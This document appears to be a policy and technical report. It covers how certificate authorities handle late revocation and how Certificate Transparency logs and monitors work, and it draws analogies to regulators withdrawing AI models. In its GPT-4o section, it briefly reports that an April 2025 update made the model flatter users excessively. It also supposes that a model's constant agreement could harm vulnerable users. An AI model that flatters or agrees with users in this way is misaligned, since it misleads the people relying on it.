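A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its key was stolen or the check of who controls the domain was unreliable. It has five days for most other faults, including any breach of the industry's rules in issuing the certificate, even a harmless one. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) introduced the five-day limit by ballot. Under a September draft of the rules from the CA/Browser Forum (2026), an authority choosing a revocation date should consider how serious the problem is and whom revocation would hurt, but the date must still fall within the limit.

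A post titled *issuance to subscribers who cannot tolerate prompt revocation* quotes the clause in which every customer accepts in advance that the authority may revoke a certificate immediately. The post complains that many customers then cannot replace the certificate in time, or are unwilling to spend what that would take.

The authority has reasons to give in. Its revenue comes from its customers, not from the visitors whom revocation protects. Revocation also often means disrupting those customers' business because of the authority's own mistake.

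### Let's Encrypt leaves 1.3 million certificates in place

On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked CAA records, which domain owners use to list the authorities that may issue certificates for their domains. When a certificate covered several domains, the software could recheck one and miss a new prohibition on another. The bug affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those then active.

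*Let's Encrypt*, a report by jaas on Mozilla's public bug tracker, records that the authority asked for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exemptions, but said each authority had to decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than the delay, and then explain its decision publicly. Stradling later suspected that some authorities treated this guidance as permission to delay.

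By the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56% of the total. It gave priority to 445 of them because their domains' current records forbade it to issue certificates. Customers had already replaced nearly all the other revoked certificates. Let's Encrypt did not revoke the remaining 1,336,893, most of which were still in use.

Let's Encrypt argued that revoking those certificates would have damaged security. Visitors who saw an error page would search for a way around it, and the top Google result for Firefox's error message told them how to turn off revocation checks. Few would turn the checks back on. Others would learn to ignore other security warnings too. If this argument is right, mass revocation becomes harder to justify as browsers get better at enforcing it, because more people see the errors.

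The delay did less damage because the certificates lasted only 90 days. Let's Encrypt kept revoking certificates as customers replaced them. About half of the remaining certificates had expired or been revoked by 27 March, and the last expired or was revoked on 29 May. Let's Encrypt couldn't finish the revocations in five days, and an authority with the same bug would now have only one, because the September 2026 draft applies the 24-hour limit to faulty CAA checks.

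### A court order stops DigiCert

In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found that one of its methods for checking control of a domain had left out an underscore. It had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. Rowley wrote in DigiCert's first report that the company didn't expect to delay revocation.

DigiCert took about 20 hours after that report to identify the certificates and notify customers, partly because the only team able to search the data was not readily available (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*). It started counting the 24 hours when it had the list of certificates, and said the rules were ambiguous about the starting point. An authority that counts this way can push back its deadline by investigating slowly.

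One customer, the health payments company Alegeus, went to a federal court in Utah. About 20 hours after DigiCert's notice, the court issued a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation until a judge can consider the case properly. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for an industry meeting, lists the four things a company must show and what Alegeus argued:

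- It would suffer irreparable harm, because people would lose access to their healthcare accounts.
- It was likely to win the case, because DigiCert had promised valid certificates and supplied faulty ones.
- It would suffer more from revocation than DigiCert would from waiting.
- The order was in the public interest, because revocation would hurt millions of consumers and a seven-day delay would matter little.

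According to the slides, the court did not have all the contract documents, and the industry's rules required Alegeus to accept immediate revocation. Nobody had explained to the judge how prompt revocation benefits the public. Those benefits are spread across everyone who uses the web, while Alegeus could describe its own losses in detail.

The order protected only Alegeus. A participant in a later Mozilla discussion put the number of certificates behind the dispute at 70. But within an hour DigiCert had decided to allow up to five days for all 83,267. DigiCert (2024) told customers in a notice to email a description of their "exceptional circumstances". So many did that its staff couldn't sort the real emergencies from the rest, and on 1 August DigiCert postponed revoking every certificate that customers hadn't yet replaced. It finished the revocations on 3 August.

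Some customers mistook the warning email for phishing, and others said they never received it. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand. DigiCert found that even some with automated systems couldn't replace them within 24 hours.

One commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterward, which would have left them no time to sue. This would have worked against Alegeus, but it would also have cut people off from their healthcare accounts because of a missing underscore. Revoking without notice is easier to defend when someone is already using a stolen key.

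### How browsers discipline an issuer

Browser makers do not fine an authority that misses deadlines. They stop trusting it, usually in stages so that websites have time to move.

Symantec lost Chrome's trust after investigators found that it had let several outside organizations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says Symantec had known for some time about security problems at these organizations. In Entrust's case, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a commentary on the Alegeus case, says many of those failures were late revocations.

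| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for new certificates in Chrome | 1 December 2017 | 11 November 2024 |
| Certificates issued before the cut-off | Chrome rejected those from before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest in October 2018 | Chrome accepts them until they expire |
| What customers had to do | Replace certificates before they expired | Go to another authority for the next certificate |

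The difference probably reflects what had gone wrong at each company. Nobody could be sure that Symantec's old certificates had been issued to the right people, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the ones Chrome rejected first as the most at risk. Entrust's existing certificates were less of a concern than how the company would handle the next incident.

Even a staged removal can meet resistance. Mozilla postponed the last step against Symantec in Firefox because well over 1% of the million most popular sites still used the affected certificates. These sites had not switched even though DigiCert, which had taken over Symantec's business, was replacing the certificates for free.

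In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's president, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing and promised to improve. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-offs for later the same November, according to a page by Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Google had announced its decision a month before DigiCert's incident, which may explain why DigiCert at first refused every request for delay.

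The threat is vague, however. Google's root program told DigiCert that it would not impose a sanction for a single delay alone and would look at the wider context. Jeremy Rowley, who had filed DigiCert's report, complained in the debate Wilson opened that authorities have to guess which violations will make browsers stop trusting them. Clear consequences would make it easier for an authority's staff to refuse a large customer. But a rule that removed every authority that revoked late would have removed Let's Encrypt in 2020, along with the certificates of a large part of the web.

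Mozilla chose to state the duty to revoke on time more firmly. *Enhancing CA Practices*, which introduces Mozilla's revised policy, repeats that Mozilla grants no exceptions and says that authorities' contracts must require customers to cooperate with the revocation deadlines.

### Planning and rehearsing a mass revocation

In December 2024, Wilson proposed that every authority revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates a year as a test. Supporters wanted to find the customers who couldn't cope with a revocation before there was an emergency. Matt Palmer, a security researcher, remarked that ransomware had done more to make companies prepare for disasters than decades of education.

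Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo replied that the test would show little, because an authority can telephone 30 customers but not 30,000. With about 55 authorities and a billion certificates, any particular certificate had about a one in 600,000 chance of being picked, too small to make its owner prepare. Rich Salz of Akamai, which delivers content for many large websites, objected that customers don't pay an authority to take their sites down.

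The objectors largely won. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires each certificate authority to have a mass revocation plan and test it every year. Authorities voted for it 29 to none, with Entrust abstaining. The plan must include measurable thresholds for when it applies, current contact details for customers, and target times for each step. The tests can be discussions or simulations, but they must not revoke certificates that customers are using.

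Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* adds that an independent assessor must review an authority's mass revocation plan. Its sample plan applies when at least 100 certificates, or 1% of the authority's total, are affected. A review can catch missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities, but it can't show whether customers will act on the warning. In late 2025, the Chinese authority SHECA reported a delay in revoking 6,920 certificates, even though it said it was following its plan.

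AI regulators could run more realistic tests, because they can briefly stop a hosted model and restart it. One hospital could switch Heron off for an hour on a quiet afternoon while its pharmacists check prescriptions by hand. This would show the hospital how many staff it needs for manual checks and the regulator whether the order arrived.

### Can something be too widely used to revoke?

Authorities and customers who ask for delay usually rely on an argument with four premises:

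1. Abruptly withdrawing something that many people depend on causes serious harm.
2. Leaving it in place a little longer causes less harm.
3. Nobody can replace it before the deadline.
4. The authority should do whatever causes less harm.

It follows that the authority should miss the deadline.

The argument is most convincing for the Let's Encrypt certificates that lasted one second too long. Let's Encrypt's *2021.06.08 Certificate Lifetime Incident (valid for an extra one second)* (2021) explains that the authority had added exactly 90 days to the start time, but the certificate standard counts both the first and the last second. In a discussion of Wilson's *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (2024), Aaron Gable, a Let's Encrypt engineer, put the number affected at 185 million and estimated that the same mistake in 2024 would affect over 400 million. Revoking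 them all would have caused enormous disruption to correct an error that helped no attacker.

That case mainly shows that rules shouldn't require fast revocation for trivial faults. The second premise is less certain when the fault could hurt someone. DigiCert's incident report gave the number of certificates and described the customers' difficulties, but did not estimate the risk that delay posed to visitors.

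A regulator could compare the two harms directly. Let *f* be the expected number of serious errors a day if a faulty model stays in use, *s* the number if users have to manage without it, and *T* the days they need to install a good replacement:

harm from waiting = *f* × *T*  
harm from stopping now = *s* × *T*

Suppose a faulty Heron would cause two serious errors a day across all its hospitals, while overworked pharmacists checking by hand would cause five. If a replacement takes 30 days, waiting for it would lead to 60 errors and stopping immediately would lead to 150, so the regulator should wait. If the fault caused ten errors a day, stopping would be better. The replacement time doesn't affect which choice is better, but it determines how much harm either one does. With the original fault and a replacement ready in two days, waiting would lead to four errors and stopping to ten.

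This calculation wrongly treats *T* as fixed, when customers largely control it. If they expect the regulator to wait whenever they are unprepared, they save money by not preparing. The largest customers gain most, since their outages would do the most damage. A delay that is sensible on its own may still make the next one more likely.

Preparation can counter the third premise. After 2020, Let's Encrypt began developing a way for an authority to tell a website's software to fetch a new certificate before the authority revokes the old one. Several authorities now use the result, called ARI, but in 2024 Google's root program described its adoption as still limited. Palmer warned that many people who obtain certificates automatically still install them by hand.

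AI customers can automate the switch too, as Notion did when it moved its agents from Fable 5 to an older Claude model. But a substitute model may answer differently, whereas a new certificate does the same job as the old one. A hospital would need to test the substitute on its own prescriptions beforehand, and again after either model changes. The substitute also shouldn't share the revoked model's fault, which rules out another version built on the same weights.

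If a tested substitute isn't available everywhere, the regulator could stage the deadline. It could ban new installations of Heron immediately and, starting the next day, require a pharmacist to confirm every approval. Hospitals with a substitute could have a week to switch, and the others a month. This reduces *f* while the hospitals prepare, so for a moderate fault it's better than a general delay or an immediate shutdown. Even a week would be too long for a fault that kills patients.

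Hospitals might prefer exemptions agreed in advance. Mozilla rejected that idea for websites because too many sites would apply and some critical ones would forget to. Wilson proposed that a company officer sign each request for delay, that the certificate authority publish the requests it granted, and that the domains involved then receive only short-lived certificates. A customer could get more time in an emergency, but would have to become better at replacing certificates afterward. Critics called the proposal too complex, and Mozilla dropped it within three months. An AI regulator has far fewer customers to track, so it could more easily make the scheme work. For instance, it could give a hospital that obtained a delay only permits that expire monthly.

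Some revocations could also become unnecessary. Ryan Dickson of Google's root program suggested checking control of a domain in three ways, so that a certificate would remain justified if one method later proved faulty. Likewise, if two laboratories had tested Heron independently and one turned out to have invented its results, the regulator could keep the authorization in force while a third repeated the tests.

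### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users can resist the withdrawal of an AI model even when its developer can switch it off at once. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from the choices in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had grown attached to its warm manner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

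OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

OpenAI chose to withdraw GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it lost little by reversing the decision. The episode is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency, but it does show that users decide whether a substitute is good enough. GPT-5 did better on most tests of ability, but it wasn't a replacement for people who valued GPT-4o's personality.

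An earlier withdrawal had gone more smoothly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and within days it restored the previous version, which users already knew. Keeping the last approved version ready to run would make many AI revocations easier, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

The six months between GPT-4o's return and its retirement resemble a staged deadline, since most users switched to newer models voluntarily. A regulator would have a harder choice if a quality people liked were also the cause of harm. For example, if a model's constant agreement harmed vulnerable users, some of those most at risk might also be the most opposed to losing it, and waiting for them to switch would not protect them.

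### Who could discipline an AI authority

An AI authority could fail by never revoking anything, since users complain loudly about losing a model, while people harmed by the model may not know it was the cause. The authority could also revoke authorizations arbitrarily, to punish a developer or help a rival. Courts, legislatures and competing approvers differ in which of these failures they can correct.

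Courts are better at stopping an arbitrary revocation. Alegeus obtained its court order in less than a day, and an AI developer could do the same if the law allowed it. But a judge deciding that quickly may hear much more about the developer's losses than about the risk to the public, so the authority should have a summary of its evidence ready before it acts. A dispute can also end too quickly for a court to review it. The legal challenge to the June 2026 order ended without a ruling once the government lifted the controls.

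Courts can do much less about an authority that never revokes. A challenger would have to show that the inaction had harmed them. American judges have also presumed, since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. A law that said the authority "must" revoke under stated conditions would give courts a definite standard to apply.

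Legislatures can write such a law, question the authority's head in public, or replace the authority. But they tend to act after the event, as when Congress held its hearing on the June order in July, when Fable 5 was already back. Legislators also hear more often from voters who have lost a popular model than from people a revocation protected, so political pressure may make a cautious authority even slower to act.

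Having several independent approvers would be closer to how the web works. If hospitals accepted authorizations from three testing bodies, a developer could leave one that revoked arbitrarily, and hospitals could stop accepting one that never revoked. However, developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient body. Salz warned during the Mozilla debate that Akamai would probably consider disruptive revocation tests when choosing its certificate authorities.

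On the web, browser makers counter this pressure because they can drop an authority without losing any fees. AI would need a similar overseer that takes no money from developers or testing bodies. The EU's notifying authorities have this role for bodies that certify high-risk systems. Cloud platforms could also refuse a discredited body's authorizations, but the largest platforms develop or invest in AI models and might be lenient with a body that approves those models.

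An overseer that dropped a testing body would have to decide what to do about the models the body had already approved. If the body had merely been slow to revoke, the overseer could let those authorizations expire, as Entrust's certificates did within about 13 months. EU rules allow certificates to last four or five years, so the same policy there would leave a discredited body's approvals in use for most of that time. If the body had skipped its tests, the overseer would have to follow the Symantec example and set dates for retesting, starting with the most dangerous models.

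Public incident reports put some pressure on an authority even when no one can replace it. DigiCert's report on its delay listed a single remedy, ARI, with a due date of 19 January 2038. Readers noticed, and DigiCert changed the date to 15 December 2024. Other commenters asked why it had taken 20 hours to find the certificates and whether it had fought the court order hard enough. An AI authority that had to publish a similar report after every missed deadline would face such questions from hospitals, competing developers and the press.

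## How Certificate Transparency works and became compulsory

An authority can report only the mistakes it knows about. In 2011, attackers forged certificates in the name of the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, which did not know how many there were. Someone used one of them against people in Iran for weeks. That attack led engineers to design Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that lets anyone see which certificates the authorities have issued. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed evidence of logging.

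### The DigiNotar forgeries

Attackers were active on DigiNotar's servers from 17 June to 22 July 2011. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach for DigiNotar. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, reports 531 forged certificates. Of these, 344 carried a domain name. They covered only 46 different names because the attackers forged many certificates for the same names, including 26 for Google's subdomains and 25 for the CIA's website. The other 187 imitated the names of well-known certificate authorities.

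DigiNotar found the first 128 forged certificates during its daily security check on 19 July and had revoked 333 by the end of the month. It missed a Google certificate that the attackers had created on 10 July. Staff could not have found that certificate by searching DigiNotar's records, because the records did not contain its serial number.

From 4 August, someone used the certificate to intercept connections to Google. Prins found that DigiNotar's status server had received queries about it from about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. The interceptor could have read users' email and copied the cookies that kept them logged in. *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")*, on the blog Shostack + Friends, warns that the address count gives only a limited picture of who was affected. Several people can share one address, and software that did not check for revocation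 sent no query.

The victims' browsers could reach the status server, but it returned "good" even for serial numbers missing from DigiNotar's records. On 1 September, DigiNotar reconfigured the server to return "revoked" for unknown certificates.

An Iranian user exposed the forgery on 27 August by asking on a Google forum about a Chrome warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, a protection that most websites lacked. DigiNotar revoked the certificate two days later. It had existed for 50 days, and for the first 48, nobody who would have revoked it knew about it.

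Browser makers couldn't block only the forged certificates because they had no complete list of them. The attackers had deleted log files, so the true number is still unknown, according to *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defense center, CCDCOE. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla therefore sent out updates that removed trust in DigiNotar altogether. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that this disrupted Dutch government services that depended on DigiNotar's certificates.

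### From submission to a signed promise

CT doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. It makes the certificate public, so that the owner of the domain has a chance to notice. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), from a company that monitors the logs, describes the usual procedure:

1. The certificate authority prepares a "precertificate" containing the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
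2. It sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
4. The authority puts these timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
5. A browser that visits the site checks the timestamps against its list of recognized logs. If there are too few, it shows an error page.

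Meanwhile, each log adds the entry to its public record. Monitors, which may be commercial services or domain owners, download new entries and look for certificates that the owners did not request.

While a page loads, the browser only verifies signatures that arrive with the certificate and does not contact a log. A broken log or a hotel's sign-in page therefore can't interrupt the check, and the log's operator does not learn who is visiting which site. This meant browser makers could refuse certificates without timestamps, although they had never risked refusing certificates over missing revocation answers. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chrome took a median of 1.1 milliseconds to check the timestamps.

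A website can also send the timestamps separately during the connection. It used to be able to attach them to a stapled revocation answer too, but in May 2026 Chrome stopped counting timestamps sent that way. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, reported that far fewer than one in ten million connections used this method.

### Proving what a log contains

A timestamp proves only that the log's operator promised to publish an entry. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree so that outsiders can check that the operator kept the promise and has not rewritten the log since. Let's Encrypt (2025) describes this as a binary tree in which every node holds a hash of the two nodes below it. The certificates are at the bottom, and the operator signs the hash at the top.

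In this example, a log holds eight certificates. H is the hash function, *h*₁ is the hash of certificate 1, and *h*₁₂ is the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top, signed by the operator | H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) |
| Second | *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈ |
| Third | *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈ |
| Bottom | *h*₁ to *h*₈ |

Suppose a website's owner wants proof that certificate 3 is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The owner then rebuilds the path to the top:

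1. Hash certificate 3 to get *h*₃.
2. Combine *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
3. Combine *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ to get the top hash, and compare it with the one the operator signed.

If the two match, certificate 3 is in the tree. An operator who had left it out would need to find false hashes that produce the same result, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

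A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the signed top hash, H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆), when the log had six certificates. After adding two more, the operator sends the monitor *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. From the first two, the monitor recomputes the old top hash and checks it against the saved copy. From all three, it computes H(*h*₁₂₃₄, H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)) and checks that against the new top hash. If both match, the first six certificates have not changed. If the operator had since deleted certificate 3, *h*₁₂₃₄ would be different, and no set of hashes would pass both checks.

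These proofs stay small because each level of the tree has half as many nodes as the one below it. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash. Thirty levels hold 1.07 billion entries and 31 hold 2.15 billion, so a log of two billion needs 31 hashes, which total 992 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 5.93 kilobytes per record. At that size, downloading all two billion entries would mean transferring about 12 terabytes.

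A forged certificate gets the same proof of logging as a genuine one. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from Certificate Transparency for their model-signing tool, stress that an entry in the log does not mean the certificate is good.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google introduced the CT requirement in stages, because requiring it for the whole web at once would have made Chrome block every site whose certificate authority was not ready. Other browser makers followed.

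| Date | Who required logging | Which certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Chrome | "Extended validation" certificates, if the owner's name was to appear in the address bar |
| June 2016 | Chrome | New certificates from Symantec, which had issued some improperly |
| September 2017 | Chrome | Those of any website that asked for the check |
| July 2018 | Chrome | All issued after 30 April 2018 |
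| October 2018 | Apple | Newly issued certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop computers | Certificates from authorities in Mozilla's root program |

The first stage had a mild penalty. A site with an unlogged certificate still opened, but Chrome stopped showing the company's name beside the address. Google announced this in September 2013, yet most authorities did not start adding timestamps until the month before the deadline. Chrome also exempted older certificates that were already in the logs. At first, that exemption kept the name visible on more than 70% of connections using such certificates.

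Stark and colleagues measured the effects with data from Chrome users, Google's web crawler and the logs. In the week ending 1 February 2018, before logging became a general requirement, 63.2% of encrypted connections already met Chrome's rules. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 54% of those with encryption complied. A few companies accounted for much of this compliance. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, logged every certificate it obtained, and its certificates made up 42.4% of the compliant ones among those popular sites.

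By the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required logging for 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Chrome was blocking about one encrypted connection in 500. Many of the blocked connections were for images or scripts, so a user might not have noticed. Missing or invalid timestamps caused 3.4% of the certificate warnings that stopped a page from loading.

The failures often affected important sites. Of the ten sites that caused the most CT errors that week, eight belonged to governments, and none of the ten had any timestamps. In an earlier sample, the main cause of errors was a Symantec option that hid parts of a domain name in the logs. Symantec intended it for private internal sites, but several large public websites had selected it by accident.

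Users did not react as Google hoped, clicking through 49% of the CT warnings, compared with 28.2% of certificate warnings in general. Stark and colleagues also read 75 threads on Chrome's help forum, and in 19% of them users noted that the site worked in another browser. If only one browser enforces a protection, users may simply switch to another.

Most of the researchers worked at Google, which had written the policy they were evaluating, but outsiders had no comparable view of what users saw. The low error rate is also consistent with how CT works, since the certificate authority normally submits the certificate and inserts the timestamps, leaving the website's owner nothing to do. Must-Staple, by contrast, required each site to request it and depended on the site's server working properly. A requirement is far easier to enforce when a few dozen companies can meet it on behalf of everyone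 else.

Firefox took longer partly because its first version of the check slowed the browser, and engineers had not found the cause after more than a year. Google has since extended the duty to issuers. According to DigiCert (2026), Chrome's root program has required certificate authorities to log all website certificates since 15 June 2026. DigiCert now logs test certificates too.

### Two versions of the same log

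Removing an entry from a log is sure to be detected only if everyone sees the same tree. Suppose certificate 3 in the eight-entry log was forged to impersonate a bank. A dishonest operator could build a second tree with a harmless certificate in third place, show that tree to monitors, and show the original to the attacker's victims. The operator could produce valid proofs of both kinds for each tree.

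But the two trees would have different top hashes. Anyone who obtained both would have the operator's signatures on two incompatible versions of the log, which would prove that the operator had cheated. Li and colleagues describe "gossip" systems, in which browsers, websites and monitors would exchange the top hashes they had seen, but few have adopted them.

Browsers make forged certificates harder to hide by requiring timestamps from at least two logs. In 2018, Chrome required one log run by Google and one run by someone else. An attacker would need a certificate authority's signature and the cooperation or stolen keys of at least two log operators. The requirement also helps when a log fails by accident, since a certificate may still have enough valid timestamps from other logs.

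Logs sometimes fail. Of the 88 public logs that Li and colleagues listed in October 2018, 19 had shut down and 13 were running with errors. Chrome had withdrawn good standing from six of the 32 logs on its built-in list, five of them because they no longer operated. In October 2025, Google revised its rules for log operators to clarify how it judges the severity of such incidents (DeBlasio, 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

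New logs open and old ones close, so an outdated browser may not recognize the logs that new certificates use. Chrome, Firefox and Edge therefore stop enforcing CT once they are 70 days out of date, according to the blog agwa.name. CT then fails open, as the old revocation checks did, but an attacker would have to block a browser's updates for more than two months to exploit this.

Apps can't always be updated so easily. Some developers copied Chrome's list of logs into their own software, which stopped working properly as the list changed. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Google froze these copied lists and added two "mimic" logs whose signing keys are public. The apps keep working, but anyone can make a timestamp that they will accept, so CT no longer protects their users. Google also planned to break the apps briefly, from July 2026, to get the attention of developers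 it couldn't reach. In the discussion *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, one developer asked for an exemption, warning that this would cut off millions of older clients.

### Monitors that miss certificates

A public log protects a domain only if someone reads it. Li and colleagues found that the logs were far too large for most domain owners to read. Even the smallest useful set, nine logs run by Google, was growing by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. A small business would have to download and decode all those records to look for a handful of its own certificates.

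Most owners therefore depend on monitoring services. On 27 October 2018, Li and colleagues asked five of these services for every unexpired certificate belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. They combined the results into a set of 382,051 certificates covering 982 sites, then checked how much of that set each service had returned.

| Monitor | Share of certificates missing | Sites with incomplete results |
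|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

The missing certificates were concentrated among sites with very many certificates. SSLMate, for example, missed an average of about 1,100 per site at the 164 sites where its results were incomplete. A typical small site probably had fewer gaps, but the researchers also tested 5,000 less popular sites, and no service was complete for all of them. The combined set could itself be incomplete, in which case the true gaps were larger.

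Delays were another problem because they give an attacker time to use a forged certificate. The researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and waited for the monitors to report them. Four services returned all of them within eight hours of submission. Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

These results are eight years old and the services have changed, so the percentages are a poor guide to monitors today. The log can prove that an entry is present, but a monitor still gives its customer no proof that it has reported every relevant entry.

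### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even a company that runs its own logs and monitor can miss a certificate. Cloudflare operates 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, all of which appeared in public logs.

The first public warning came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, when a post on the forum Hacker News pointed out a suspicious certificate. Over the next two days, two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's official channel, but staff misjudged both reports. The response began only after a message to a public CT mailing list on 3 September.

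Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons for the failure. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. The alerts it did send were poorly filtered, and staff could not keep up with the many that concerned legitimate certificates. Because there were so many alerts, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all of its domains.

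Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had typed in the wrong address. It also said it had kept the private keys in its own systems and then destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did, so programs on Windows could have accepted the certificates.

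Fina had already revoked nine of the 12 certificates by itself, some within minutes, which suggests that its staff knew something was wrong with them. The other three were still valid when the public found out. Microsoft began blocking those three on the evening of 3 September, and Fina revoked them the next morning, about 19 hours after the mailing-list message.

The logs did make the investigation much easier than DigiNotar's. Within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates, and it soon had all 12. It also checked the logs for forged certificates for its other names and found none. But this depended on some luck, because most programs that look up addresses don't require timestamps, so Fina's certificates would have worked in them even if nobody had logged them.

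Cloudflare promised better alerts and said it was working to bring CT to programs other than browsers. It also advised anyone who maintains a list of trusted authorities to require all of them to log their certificates.

### Recording revocations as well

CT records the certificates that authorities issue, but not their revocations, and revocation lists come with no comparable proofs. An authority could give a browser maker one revocation list and a website's owner another, or quietly drop a certificate from the list after a customer complained. Each list would carry a valid signature, so someone would have to compare the copies to discover the difference.

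Logging each revocation would not be enough. The tree in the eight-entry example can prove that an entry is present, but a browser needs proof that no revocation exists for the certificate it is checking. Proving that from a list kept in order of arrival would mean reading the whole list.

CTng, an academic design for a successor to CT, avoids this problem by giving every certificate a fixed position in a string of bits. If an authority has issued eight certificates and revoked the third, its string is 00100000. A browser that knows a certificate's position can read from the string whether the authority has revoked it. Most of the bits are zeros, so a long string compresses well. The authority signs a hash of the string together with the date and publishes a new version at regular intervals.

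Independent monitors then compare what they have received. If an authority signs two different strings for the same date, the monitors have proof of misconduct that they can pass on to everyone. If they find no conflict, they add their own signatures. A browser accepts the data only with signatures from more monitors than could all be dishonest:

signatures required = *f* + 1

Here *f* is the largest number of monitors that might be corrupt. If *f* is eight, the browser requires nine signatures, so at least one comes from an honest monitor that checked for conflicts. CTng applies the same rule to the logs of issued certificates, so it would also prevent an operator from showing different logs to different people.

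No major browser uses this design. It depends on that value of *f* being right, and it needs a larger group of reliable monitors than the web has now. Browsers would also have to fetch and enforce the results.

Even perfect revocation records would prove only that the first of Liu and colleagues' six stages had happened, not that anyone had obeyed the revocation.

### Cheaper logs

The original logs answer each request for a proof individually, which requires a large database and a lot of computing. Newer "static" logs divide the tree into files called tiles, each with 256 certificates or hashes, and the reader assembles the proof from them. Let's Encrypt, which has run both kinds, reports that static logs cost much less to operate and are available more of the time.

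A tile of 256 hashes covers eight levels of the tree, so a reader needs about four tiles to compute a 31-level proof. Those tiles total 32 kilobytes, compared with one kilobyte for a ready-made proof. But the log's operator can serve the same files to everyone, and copies can be stored close to readers, as with ordinary web pages.

When Chrome first accepted static logs in 2025, it still required each certificate to have a timestamp from a log of the older kind. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that Google kept this requirement because the new software might fail in several logs at once, and because monitors that couldn't yet read the new format would have missed certificates. By November three operators were running approved static logs, many large monitors could read them, and Google proposed dropping the requirement. Because updating every copy of Chrome takes time, certificate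 authorities could not have relied on the change before mid-March 2026.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

A more radical redesign is under way because of quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures that authorities, websites and logs use today. Replacements exist, but they are much bigger. A signature in ECDSA, a common current scheme, is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of its main post-quantum replacement, ML-DSA, is 2,420. The three signatures in a certificate with two log timestamps, one from the authority and one for each timestamp, would grow from 192 bytes in total to 7,260.

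Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, reports that post-quantum certificates make the opening exchange between browser and website grow five to more than 20 times. This growth can slow or break connections. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that exchanges larger than 10 kilobytes would fail on about 5% of real connections.

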